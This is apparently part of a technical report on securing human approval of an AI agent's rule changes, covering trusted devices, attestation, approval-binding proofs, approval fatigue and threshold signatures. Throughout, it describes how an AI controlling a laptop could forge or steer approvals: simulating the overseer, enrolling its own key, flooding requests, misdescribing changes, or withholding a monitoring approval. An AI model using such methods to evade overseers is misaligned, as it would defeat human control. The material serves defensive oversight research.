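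The other requirement is that the protocol be approval-binding, meaning that every acceptable proof is for a message that A was asked about and approved. This must hold even if the AI interferes with enrolment, starts any number of requests at once and decides which ones A approves. For example, if the AI persuades A to approve a hundred harmless changes, those approvals must not help it forge an approval for version 13.

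In the model, signatures cannot be forged and random values cannot be guessed. The model does not cover replay, so the company would have to put a nonce in each request.

### Why the laptop alone is not enough

Breckenridge and colleagues used an imitation argument to prove that no complete protocol is approval-binding if every message between A and the service passes through the platform.

Suppose the company had a complete protocol that used only the laptop. The protocol specifies what A should do at each step, so the AI can run a simulated A that follows those instructions. The AI enrols the simulated A and then requests approval for version 13. Whenever the laptop would show A something, the AI gives it to the simulated A instead, which agrees to the change. The service receives the same messages it would receive if the real A had agreed. Since the protocol is complete, the service has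 to accept them. The real A never saw a request, so the protocol isn't approval-binding.

Extra confirmation steps don't help, because the AI can simulate those too. The theorem would hold even if A could do cryptography mentally. It applies to codes sent to an inbox on the laptop and to confirmation boxes that the agent's own software displays. In experiments by Breckenridge and colleagues, agents got past approval steps of this kind in real products.

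The proof assumes that A begins with no secrets, such as a memorized password. Basin and colleagues showed that secrets can change the result. If a human and a server already share two secret values, the human can send one of them to stand for the other, even through a dishonest computer. But each secret works only once, and in practice the person would read it from a code sheet, which is already a device in the model. An ordinary password is much weaker, because once A has typed it into the laptop, the AI can use it to approve anything.

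Adding a live image of A's face doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI can replace it with a synthetic one on its way through the laptop.

### What a trusted device has to provide

A trusted device makes secure approval possible if it has a suitable link to the human and a suitable link to the service. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient:

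- Between A and the device, either the device can show A something that the AI can't read, or A can tell the device something that the AI can't forge.
- Between the service and the device, either the service can send the device something that the AI can't read, or the device can send the service something that the AI can't forge.

If the link to A is unsuitable, the AI can impersonate A by reading everything the device shows and supplying every answer. If the link to the service is unsuitable, the AI can impersonate the device and enrol its own key.

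To prove that the conditions are sufficient, the researchers constructed protocols that work whenever the conditions hold. Suppose A has a device with its own screen and button, and its manufacturer has installed an attestation key. Enrolment then works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random challenge through the laptop.
2. The device generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside its secure hardware.
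3. It returns the public key with signed evidence that the private key is inside a genuine device. The evidence includes the challenge, so the AI can't reuse an old reply.
4. The verifier checks the evidence against the manufacturer's public key and records A's new public key.

When the request for version 13 arrives, A approves it in four more steps:

1. The verifier sends the text of the change and a nonce to the device, again through the laptop.
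2. The device displays the text on its own screen.
3. A reads it there and presses the button.
4. The device signs the text and the nonce, and the verifier checks the signature.

The laptop carries every message to and from the device, but the AI gains little from controlling the laptop. If the AI changes the text before it reaches the device, A sees the altered version on the device's screen and can refuse. If the AI changes the text after A approves it, the signature check fails. The AI can still show A a harmless summary on the laptop, so A has to rely on the device's screen.

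A device without a trustworthy button can use a code instead, provided the AI can't see its screen. The device displays the request with a fresh random code, and A types the code into the laptop to approve. The device signs only if the code and the request match its record. The AI doesn't learn the code until A enters it, and by then A has approved that request. In the model, no one can guess the code. With a six-digit code, the AI would have a one-in-a-million chance per guess, so a real device would need to limit attempts.

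The service can also enrol a device by sending it a temporary private key over a confidential channel. The device signs its own new public key with the temporary key, so the service can verify that the new key came from the device that received the temporary one. Either method of enrolment works with either method of approval.

### Overseers who hand approval to the AI

The key needs attestation because the verifier can't see A's device, and a key that the AI generated on the laptop looks just like one that the device generated. Attestation can show where the key was generated, but it doesn't necessarily rule out a copy elsewhere.

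Many cryptocurrency wallets let the owner read out a recovery phrase that can rebuild the wallet's keys if the device breaks, since losing the keys can mean losing the money. An honest overseer would keep the phrase away from the AI. But if A was tired of being interrupted, A could type the phrase into the laptop and let the AI approve everything, with signatures that would look the same as before.

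To prevent this, the device needs an *encumbered key*, one that even its owner can't export or hand to someone else's software. The term comes from blockchain research. *Crossroads* (2026) defines key encumbrance as having a policy, rather than an individual user, control a key. The policy sets who can obtain signatures on which messages, and none of those people learns the key.

A policy of this kind could also make delegation easier by letting several people or programs use a key that outsiders believe belongs to one person. *Liquefaction* (2024) points out that some blockchain systems depend on each account having a single owner to prevent vote selling. If the policy on A's approval key let the AI request signatures, the company could no longer assume that only A used the key, even though nobody could copy it.

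Breckenridge and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, under which a key is encumbered only if its owner has no way to let the AI impersonate the device. This also excludes workarounds such as registering a second device for the AI, which World ID permits. The company's verifier has to check the rules that govern A's key as well as where the key is.

A device provides a strong guarantee if it meets the conditions even when the overseer tries to delegate, and a weak one if it meets them only when the overseer is honest.

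A weak guarantee might be enough for someone protecting their own money, who has a strong reason to guard the key. It's less reassuring for the company's overseers, who may approve changes all week and suffer little if one goes wrong. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, also note that some deployed agents already send their approval requests to a language model instead of a person.

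Even with a strong guarantee, A can ask the AI what to do and then press the button every time. If A has to pass on each request personally, Breckenridge and colleagues count A as having seen and approved it.

### Which devices qualify

A device's display and controls determine how good its link to A is. A display is *trusted* if the AI can't show a false request on it, either by imitating the screen or drawing over it, and *private* if the AI can't read it. An input is *trusted* if software can't operate it, as with a physical button wired to secure hardware.

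A button conveys only "yes", so it's useful only with a trusted display. Otherwise the AI can show A a spelling correction while the device waits to sign version 13. A keypad can convey a whole message, so if A enters the details of a change directly into the device, the device receives the change A intended even without a trusted display.

Breckenridge and colleagues used these properties to classify common devices. The main results are below.

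| Device | Display | Input | Key | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman bank token | Trusted and private | PIN on its own keypad | Attested and encumbered | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax with a purpose-built app | Trusted and private | Its own buttons or touchscreen | Attested and encumbered | Strong |
| Phone with the Countersign app | Trusted, but other apps may read it | Fingerprint or face | Attested and encumbered | Strong (on iPhones, only if the operating system is intact) |
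| Bank card in a handheld reader | Trusted and private | Its own keypad | Installed by the bank, not encumbered | Weak |
| Security key without a screen | None | Touch | Attested and encumbered | None |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Trusted, but other apps may read it | Fingerprint or face, in the strictest setting | Encumbered, not attested | None |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | Untrusted | Untrusted | Neither | None |
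| Code sent by text message or email | Untrusted | Untrusted | No key | None |

The Talisman is a USB token that banks and businesses issue to their customers. It shows the action on its screen and signs only after the user enters a PIN on its keypad.

Ledger's devices, which people mostly buy to protect cryptocurrency, have suitable hardware but need different software. The installed app determines what they display and sign. The researchers found no existing Ledger app that provides the required kind of approval, so they wrote one.

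Ledger sells its devices as a safeguard against AI agents. Its Agent Stack, released in July 2026, lets an agent read balances and draft transactions but requires confirmation on the device before money moves, according to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026). This addresses the risk that an agent will spend its owner's money. The company in the running example instead needs evidence that A didn't give the AI a way to approve changes.

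Bank card readers have been in use for years. The customer enters a PIN and the transaction details on the reader, which displays a code to type into the computer, so an honest customer approves the details they entered. The guarantee is weak, however, because the secret is in the card rather than the reader. A customer could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the AI the PIN.

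A screenless security key has the opposite problem. Its private key is well protected, but the laptop controls what the key signs, as Schneier warned about secure chips. Kodathala and colleagues note the same limitation in passkeys, the login credentials that now replace many passwords: the device signs a challenge but doesn't display it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) observes that secure hardware can't distinguish a request that its operator intended from one that an attacker inserted into text the agent read.

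Push-approval apps come closer, since they show the request on a phone. Duo's weakness is that its enrolment code appears on the laptop, where an AI can read it and enrol its own key. Recent Android versions of the app seem to send attestation evidence to Duo, but Duo doesn't document how it checks the evidence and doesn't pass it on. A company that trusted Duo to do everything correctly could still get a strong guarantee on Android, but would have no proof to show an auditor. It would also have to turn off the alternatives these apps offer to people who lose access, such as text-message codes.

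Authenticator apps that generate six-digit codes fail during enrolment too, because the laptop usually displays the secret used to generate the codes as a QR code, which the AI can copy. The codes also don't identify which change A is approving.

### Countersign

Most overseers already carry a phone, which has a screen, a fingerprint or face sensor and secure hardware. Breckenridge and colleagues built *Countersign*, a prototype approval app for phones, to show that this equipment can provide a strong guarantee. They also wrote a version for Ledger devices. They tested the complete process on a Google Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex, using the manufacturers' real attestation systems.

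On Android, Countersign generates its key in the phone's secure hardware. Google's attestation identifies the app that created the key and confirms to the service that nobody can export the key and that every use requires a fingerprint or face match. Play Integrity, a separate Google service, reports whether the phone runs an unmodified, recently updated system and whether the app is genuine. Countersign requests a new report for every approval.

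When A receives a request, the app displays the text and signs exactly what it displayed. The app also prevents other apps from drawing over the screen and checks that nothing covers the text. The sensor sends its reading straight to secure hardware, so software on the phone can't fake a fingerprint. But that hardware can't detect what was on the screen when A touched the sensor, so linking the fingerprint to the displayed text depends on the app and the operating system.

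If the AI took control of the phone's operating system, it could show A one text and have the phone sign another. Play Integrity's reports reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the phone checks its system only at startup. A later attack could go unnoticed until the next restart.

iPhones provide less evidence. Apple can attest that the app is genuine and that a key is in secure hardware, but that key can't require Face ID. Countersign works around this by creating another key that does require it, and signing the new key with the attested one. The service still has to take the app's word for the Face ID requirement, and it has no equivalent of Play Integrity to show that the owner or an attacker hasn't jailbroken the phone, which means removing Apple's restrictions on its software. Apple also issues the attestation only once, so it gives no information about what has happened since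 enrolment.

The Ledger version doesn't depend on a phone's operating system. Countersign uses a key that never leaves the device's secure chip, and the chip ties each signature to the app that requested it. The chip also reads the touchscreen directly or, on the Nano X, verifies the software that reads the buttons. A confirms by pressing both buttons on the Nano X or by holding a finger on the screen of the other models. The company has fewer components to trust but must buy each overseer a device.

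No version lets A back up the signing key, because a backup would be another way to give the key to the AI, so an overseer who loses the device has to enrol a new one. The AI could try to exploit this by reporting A's device lost and enrolling its own, so the company should make replacement as strict as the original enrolment.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Google once offered a way to approve a message without trusting the phone's main operating system. According to Android's *Protected Confirmation*, an isolated part of the processor displayed the request and received the user's answer. The approval was meant to be reliable even if an attacker controlled Android, including its core, the kernel.

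The app first created a key that could sign only messages the user had confirmed, and sent the service an attestation of this restriction. For each approval, the service supplied a nonce. The protected software then displayed the prompt. If the user agreed, it produced a record for the app to sign, containing the prompt and the nonce. Android's *ConfirmationPrompt* explains that the service then had to check the signature, the nonce and the wording of the prompt.

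The wording matters because an app could attach extra data that the user never saw. Android's developer guide warns services never to assume that this data matches the prompt. If A's phone displayed only "Approve version 13?" with the rule file attached, A would have approved only those three words, not the contents of the file. Prompts also had a maximum length, so a long rule file might not have fitted on the protected screen.

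Phone makers also had to protect the input. Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* required that no component under the kernel's control be able to send a signal on the wire from a physical confirmation button, because malicious software could otherwise fake a press. The system didn't guarantee that the prompt would stay secret, but as with the small-screen device, approving a change doesn't require secrecy.

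Android has since deprecated the feature. Each phone maker had to write and maintain its own display software for the protected part of the processor, and few app developers used the result. Android's developers announced the decision in a code change, where they suggested keys that require a fingerprint or PIN as a partial replacement but acknowledged that these are less secure. Breckenridge and colleagues urge phone makers to bring back a protected confirmation screen, which would remove Countersign's main dependence on the operating system.

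### What the guarantees assume

The impossibility theorem assumes that the AI controls the whole laptop, and a separate device matters less if it doesn't. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, approval on a phone had no measurable advantage over a confirmation box that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer. But the researchers assumed that the agent didn't control that software, and they state that the box loses its independence if the agent compromises the computer. They also tested with simulated approvers and language models, not people. The result suggests that a cheap confirmation box may be good enough when the company can keep part of the laptop secure, but the box doesn't help against an AI that has taken over the operating system.

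The assumption that the AI can't physically operate the trusted device is weaker if an overseer wants to delegate approval. A Ledger's buttons respond to any press, so the overseer could have a machine press them. Countersign's phone version requires a fingerprint or face, which is harder to automate, but it is less protected against malicious software than the Ledger version.

Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the service is honest and applies the message that A approved. But if version 12 is an ordinary file on A's laptop, the AI can edit it without approval. The company has to keep the file and the enforcement point on a system the AI can't alter. The section on who counts as an overseer discusses this requirement.

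Anyone who stole a manufacturer's root key could forge attestation for its devices. Countersign on phones also depends on Google's or Apple's servers being available, while a Ledger needs its manufacturer's root key only when the manufacturer sets up the device. Google also develops frontier AI models and runs Android's attestation service, so a Google model with access to that service might be able to attest to its own approval device.

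The model includes only one human and one device, so the company has to establish separately, at enrolment, that A owns the device. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling the device from a session that A logged into before the AI gained control of the laptop, or having the device collect a biometric that the service can check. The first option requires the company to know when the laptop was still safe.

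An AI that can't forge an approval may still cause harm by blocking one. Suppose the overseers approve version 13 together with a separate change that adds monitoring for newly installed software. The AI could deliver the approval for version 13 and hold back the approval for monitoring. Both approvals would be genuine, but the overseers never intended the looser rule to apply without the monitoring. Breckenridge and colleagues leave this problem to the service, which could avoid it by treating the two changes as a single request.

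The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems but does not specify how to prove that it took place. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that strong I-HITL could provide evidence of compliance, though they acknowledge that this would be evidence of approval, not of due attention.

### The computers that run frontier models

Countersign is designed for an agent that runs on someone's own computer while the service runs somewhere else. An AI developer's internal systems don't always have that separation. If a model helps operate the infrastructure it runs on, it may have access to both the software that checks approvals and the overseers' laptops.

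Breckenridge and colleagues consider this the most important practical problem their work leaves open. By their theorem, any solution requires a service isolated from the model and trusted devices the model can't reach. They suggest that the service might run in a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or change. This would defend against a model that acts only through software, but someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract an enclave's secrets, as shown by the attacks on server processors described in the section on presence attestation.

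Isolation would also have to cover whatever carries out the change. For a rule file, the isolated service could hold the file and release a new version only after checking the approvals. A training run is harder to isolate because it may use thousands of processors for weeks, more than an enclave of the kind proposed for checking signatures could contain. Even if an overseer signed a description of the run on a trusted device and the service verified the signature, the model or its proxies could still alter the training data on machines outside the enclave.

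## Tying the approval to the exact change

A trusted device can prove that A pressed the button, but the press may still authorize the wrong change. Kodathala and colleagues point to three ways this can happen even when the signature is valid: the screen may misdescribe the change, the device may sign something other than what the screen shows, or the system may carry out something other than what the device signed.

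A trusted display keeps the AI from drawing a false request on the screen. The company must still decide what the display should show and make sure nothing changes between A's approval and the installation of version 13.

### What you see is what you sign

A signature should cover exactly what the signer saw, a goal engineers call *what you see is what you sign* (WYSIWYS). Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that this is impossible if taken literally. A device signs bits, but a person sees only an image that software produces from them, and different software may produce a different image.

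They propose a more achievable requirement: what the signer saw must mean the same as what anyone checking the signature sees, at any later time and on any system, even if the two don't look identical. For example, a faxed order is still valid if the received copy is less sharp than the original, as long as it is complete and unambiguous.

One of the later readers of a rule file is a program. A may read version 13 as an English sentence, while the enforcement point reads it as a setting in a configuration file. If the sentence requires installing from the approved list but the setting allows any source, the signature will verify even though A never saw the rule that takes effect.

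### Dynamic linking

European payment law requires the approval of an online payment to be tied to the exact transaction. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this *dynamic linking*. When a customer pays online, the bank must tell them the amount and the payee, and the code that approves the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The bank may accept each code only once and must protect the displayed information from tampering.

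The regulation doesn't say how to do this. According to the European Banking Authority, the code doesn't have to be calculated on the customer's own device. A bank could therefore calculate it and send it in a text message. For a constraint change, a texted code would have the same weakness as the emailed wallet code, because an AI that could read the message could enter the code without A.

### From a request to a signed record

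Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up that applies dynamic linking to everything an agent asks to do. It runs on a separate computer that the agent can't control. Applied to the request for version 13, it would work as follows:

1. The AI submits the request. The verifier turns it into a *canonical record*, which has fixed fields in a fixed format, so the same request always produces the same bits. The record contains the full text of version 13 but not the AI's explanation of it.
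2. The verifier stores the record and calculates its hash.
3. Trusted software draws the approval screen from the record. If the AI's explanation appears at all, it is in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. A reads the screen and approves. A's device signs the hash together with a nonce and the number of the request.
5. The verifier checks the signature, and the enforcement point installs the stored record. If the AI sends another copy with different wording, its hash doesn't match and the verifier rejects it.

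The format has to be exact, because the same change formatted differently produces a different hash. Microsoft has published a similar design. When Kodathala and colleagues tested Microsoft's software, they found that three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different hash in a verifier written in another programming language. That fault would block a valid approval but would not let a false one through.

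The screen needs equally strict rules. Two different records must never look the same, so Agent Step-Up marks invisible characters and warns the reader when it shortens a long text. It also checks what a file name or shortcut points to before calculating the hash. Version 13 has this problem too, because it refers to an approved list. If the list is a separate file that the record doesn't cover, someone could add to it after A signs, and the signature would still be valid.

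### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues judge an approval by two conditions. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce it, and it must commit to exactly the action that the system carries out. They divide these conditions into seven properties:

1. **Agent independence.** The AI can't read, forge, answer or reuse the approval, or control what A sees.
2. **Effect binding.** The change that takes effect is the one whose hash A's device signed.
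3. **Single use.** An approval expires, and it can cause at most one change.
4. **Trusted rendering.** Trusted software draws the screen from the record, apart from any text marked as the AI's.
5. **Non-repudiation.** Anyone with A's public key can confirm that A's device signed that hash for that request.
6. **Scope integrity.** If A approves a group of similar actions in advance, the approval covers only actions within the limits A saw.
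7. **Flood resistance.** The AI can't obtain approval by sending a large number of requests.

Few tools for building agents have these properties. The researchers examined ten and could test effect binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one partly passed, and four let someone change the action after the human had approved it. None of the tools produced a signed record that an outsider could check.

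Google's protocol for agent payments did better, as every attempt to alter what the user had signed failed. But its sample approval screen identified payees by a name that the merchant chooses, so two different payees could look the same.

The researchers also used proof-checking software to verify Agent Step-Up's main properties under three assumptions. The approver must decide from the trusted part of the screen, only the rightful owner may enrol the first key, and the page that displays the request must show it accurately. When they removed any one assumption, the software found an attack. Step-Up needs the third assumption because its passkeys don't display what they sign. A device that shows the request on its own screen would rely on its own software instead of the page.

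### How well binding and trusted screens worked

Kodathala and colleagues tested no people and chose the simulated approvers' error rates themselves. The results therefore show what each safeguard can stop, but not how often a person would notice an attack.

Tying each approval to a particular action gave the clearest result. Four kinds of attack that take place after approval succeeded every time without this binding, and never succeeded with Agent Step-Up.

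Trusted screens matter when the AI lies about what it is asking for. The researchers tested 609 combinations of a user's task and a malicious instruction from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. The agent described the user's task while requesting the malicious action. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. When the approver saw a screen drawn from the record, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the system allowed without asking anyone.

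The simulated approver in that test compared the whole screen with the task and never missed a difference, so 3% is a best case. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. With that approver, the success rate stayed at 54% even with the trusted screen, and fell to 5% only when the explanation was removed. This is a good reason to leave the AI's explanation off the screen for constraint changes.

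Showing only part of the record can also let more attacks through. With an approver that sometimes overlooked details, 20% of attacks got through when the screen showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when it showed the full record. Those two fields are all the European rule requires a bank to show. They may be enough for a bank transfer, but no equivalent pair of fields summarizes a change to a rule file.

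Approving on a separate device made no measurable difference, because no test attacked the display on the agent's own computer. Flooding the error-prone approver with requests worked because each new request gave the approver another chance to make a mistake. It always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited, and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time under limits that included one pending request at a time and a lockout after three refusals.

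### AI models as approvers

Because some agents already use language models as approvers, Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 current models 23 malicious requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. The models caught 30% of the malicious requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a screen generated from the record. All 15 models approved one request whose description left out an extra recipient, but they all refused it when the screen showed that recipient.

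The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the full record, but none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test materials had placeholder text where a real message would be. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

A model's approval doesn't show that a human authorized anything, even if the model is accurate. Microsoft's design doesn't accept a model's answer where a human's is required. A model could still screen requests and attach warnings before a person sees them, but the person then has to act on those warnings.

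*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 participants from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. In one group, a model approved eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven excessive actions, but participants approved the excessive ones 46% of the time.

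### Approval fatigue

Participants in another of Yan's groups had to decide on every action, and they approved 40% of the excessive ones. The assistant had described each action accurately, so a trusted screen would not have helped.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Almost 90% of the group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But about a third let it read private messages or permanently delete an old work file, neither of which the task required.

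Results from Yan's third group suggest that asking less often may not be enough to remedy *approval fatigue*, the tendency to review requests less carefully as they accumulate. Members of this group set rules in advance for what the assistant could always do, never do or do only after asking. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They chose "ask" for four-fifths of their rules, which left most decisions for later. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which requests they saw and the study recruited some of this group separately. People in all three groups felt similarly in control.

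A session of a few minutes can't show how people's reviewing changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

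Reviewers may have approved more of the code because it improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments, and approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period. The researchers think habit under a growing workload is the more likely explanation. They suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person.

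Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

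People also rarely suspect an assistant they have chosen to use. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), by Li, Dai and colleagues, 303 people worked on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Technical experts did worse than others on some tasks because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Warnings helped when they interrupted the work and made checking easy.

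If A approves routine changes all week, version 13 may look like another one. If A refuses it, the AI may come back with a differently worded request. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task when they are denied permission.

### Changes that are harmless only one at a time

A careful overseer can still go wrong by judging each change separately. Version 13 lets the agent install anything on an approved list. Suppose version 14 lets the agent add items to that list, to save the overseers time. Each change looks modest, but together they let the agent install anything.

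*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in everyday tasks. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The request shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, but it doesn't show that the report contains raw invoices, which the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

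The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
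| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen, which the researchers call a *consent ledger*, added no new facts but connected the earlier steps to the current request. It may have helped more than the log did, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, it made no difference, and people using either screen approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. Real overseers would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and might be less alert.

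Software can do some of this work. In a separate test, a monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from detected 89% of violations. When the monitor was allowed to block actions, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52. But the monitor needs a stated restriction to check against, so it could have caught the combination of versions 13 and 14 only if the company had written down that the agent must not choose its own software.

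Ordinary permissions don't express such limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a credential that lets an agent read documents and send email but can't include a rule against combining the two to send confidential data outside the company. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the research they reviewed that limits an agent's cumulative use of information to what the original task needs.

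European payment law partly solves this for batches of payments by requiring the approval code to be specific to the total amount and to all the payees. Even this is difficult in practice, because a single batch might contain thousands of account numbers, as someone pointed out in a question to the European Banking Authority. Rule changes can't be added up as payments can, so someone has to work out what they allow in combination.

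### Changes nobody can read

A can read the new rule in version 13, but can't read a change to a model's training data or to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A's device can still sign the hash of a huge dataset or a full set of weights as easily as the hash of a sentence, and the company can then detect any later substitution. The signature would tie A to that exact data or those exact weights without showing that A had any idea what the change would do to the model.

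Cryptocurrency wallets have a smaller version of this problem, because they often ask people to approve computer code or long strings of characters. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) showed simulated requests to 30 people, most of them experienced users. Forty percent would have signed a fraudulent request and 47% would have signed an ordinary login, so participants could barely tell the two apart. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for both.

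Qin and Duan then built a tool that translates requests into plain language and highlights risks. In an experiment with 128 people, those who used it were better at spotting risky requests and found the task less demanding. The tool works because software can calculate the effect of a wallet request in advance. But nobody can predict from a dataset how the finished model will behave in every situation, so A couldn't learn from a translation everything that approving a training run would allow.

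That leaves A with a description of the run. If the AI writes it, A is again approving the AI's own account. Hossain and colleagues warn that even a summary from trusted software can mislead people if it is wrong but sounds confident. They recommend linking every statement to evidence the reader can inspect and showing clearly where evidence is missing. That would let A check claims about what is in the data, but not predictions about what the model will learn from it.

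### Delegation records and the intent gap

So far A has approved each change directly. In many systems, a person instead gives an agent a general task, and that agent passes parts of it to other agents. A *delegation record* is meant to show that an action at the end of such a chain can be traced to a human.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes one such format, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol. At the start of a session, the issuing system creates a signed token that identifies the person and records what they authorized. The token can also specify which tools agents may use and how many times they may pass the task on. It expires after 24 hours by default. Each agent that receives the task adds an entry describing what it is about to do, with a signature that covers that entry and all earlier ones. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can check the whole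 chain offline and detect altered or invented entries.

HDP records what the person authorized but doesn't enforce it. Other software has to check whether an action fits the stated task. In the first version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded a step but not that the named agent took it. An agent misled by a malicious message can also add a genuine entry that misdescribes its action.

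Suppose A tells an agent to keep the company's development tools up to date. That agent passes the job to a second agent, which finds that the rule against installing software blocks the updates and submits version 13. Every signature in the chain is valid, and the chain leads back to A, who never meant to loosen the rule.

A signed token proves that a key was used to delegate authority, but not that the person intended the action that followed. Surapani and colleagues call this the *intent gap*. The gap is widest when a person approves a broad goal and a language model decides how to reach it, because the model's reasoning leaves no cryptographic trace. *AI Identity* (2026) also lists verifying intent among the unsolved problems of identifying AI agents.

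Surapani and colleagues see two ways to close the gap: ask the person again before any consequential action, or prove mathematically that the action falls within the original instruction. They argue that more cryptography can't close it. A proof would need a far more precise instruction than "keep the tools up to date". For version 13, the company can show A the new rule and refuse to accept a delegation record as approval.

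## Requiring several people to approve

An overseer who can read the exact change on a trusted device will still sometimes approve something harmful. They may be tired or bribed, or may misjudge the new rule. The company therefore uses *threshold authorization*, which requires at least k of n named people to approve a change before it takes effect. Here k is 3 and n is 5.

The simplest way to enforce the rule is to give each overseer a separate key and count the signatures. Cryptographers have also found ways to split a single key among several people so that no one can use it alone.

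### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open together, but no five can. This would take 462 ordinary padlocks and 252 keys for each scientist, so Shamir uses a curve instead.

To require three people to recover a secret number, a dealer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then gives each person a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three people can work out the curve and find the secret.

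Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer picks the parabola q(x) = 7 + 2x + x². The scheme keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, here 17, so q(3) = 22 becomes 5.

| Overseer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| q(x) | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |
| Share (remainder) | 10 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 8 |

For any parabola, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). A, B and C can therefore calculate 30 − 45 + 5 = −10, and adding 17 gives the secret, 7. Any other three overseers would use different multipliers but get the same answer.

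If only A and B cooperate, they can compute 30 − 45 = −15, which is equivalent to 2 modulo 17, so they know the secret is 2 plus C's share. But C's share is equally likely to be any of 17 numbers, each of which gives a different secret. A and B have therefore learned nothing about the secret, and a faster computer wouldn't help them. Real systems work the same way with a far larger prime.

Shamir pointed out that setting n to 2k − 1, as the company does, protects against both loss and theft. The overseers can still recover the secret if they lose two shares, and a thief who steals two shares can't recover it.

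Secret sharing doesn't protect the key while it is being used. Shamir imagined a company that signs cheques with a key, where each executive carries a card holding one share of it. A signing machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir noted that nobody has to protect the machine from inspection, because it stores no secrets. But it briefly holds the whole key, so an AI that controlled the machine could copy the key the first time three overseers approved something, and would never need them again. The dealer who creates the shares also knows the whole key.

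### Signing without rebuilding the key

A *threshold signature* lets several people sign together without bringing their shares of the signing key into one place. One well-known design is FROST. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify it in detail for software developers in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*.

FROST produces a Schnorr signature, a common type that one person can also make alone. A lone signer with private key s picks a fresh random number r and calculates

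z = r + c·s

where c is a hash that depends on the message, the public key and a public value derived from r. The signature consists of z and that public value, and r keeps s hidden.

With FROST, A, B and C each have a share of s, which can be written s_A, s_B and s_C. They sign as follows:

1. Each device picks its own random number and sends a public commitment to it to a *coordinator*, a program that passes messages between the devices.
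2. The coordinator sends every device the message and the full list of commitments.
3. Each device multiplies its share by c and by the multiplier from Shamir's scheme, then adds its random number. For example, A's device calculates z_A = r_A + c·3s_A.
4. The coordinator adds the three results together.

The total is

z = (r_A + r_B + r_C) + c·(3s_A − 3s_B + s_C)

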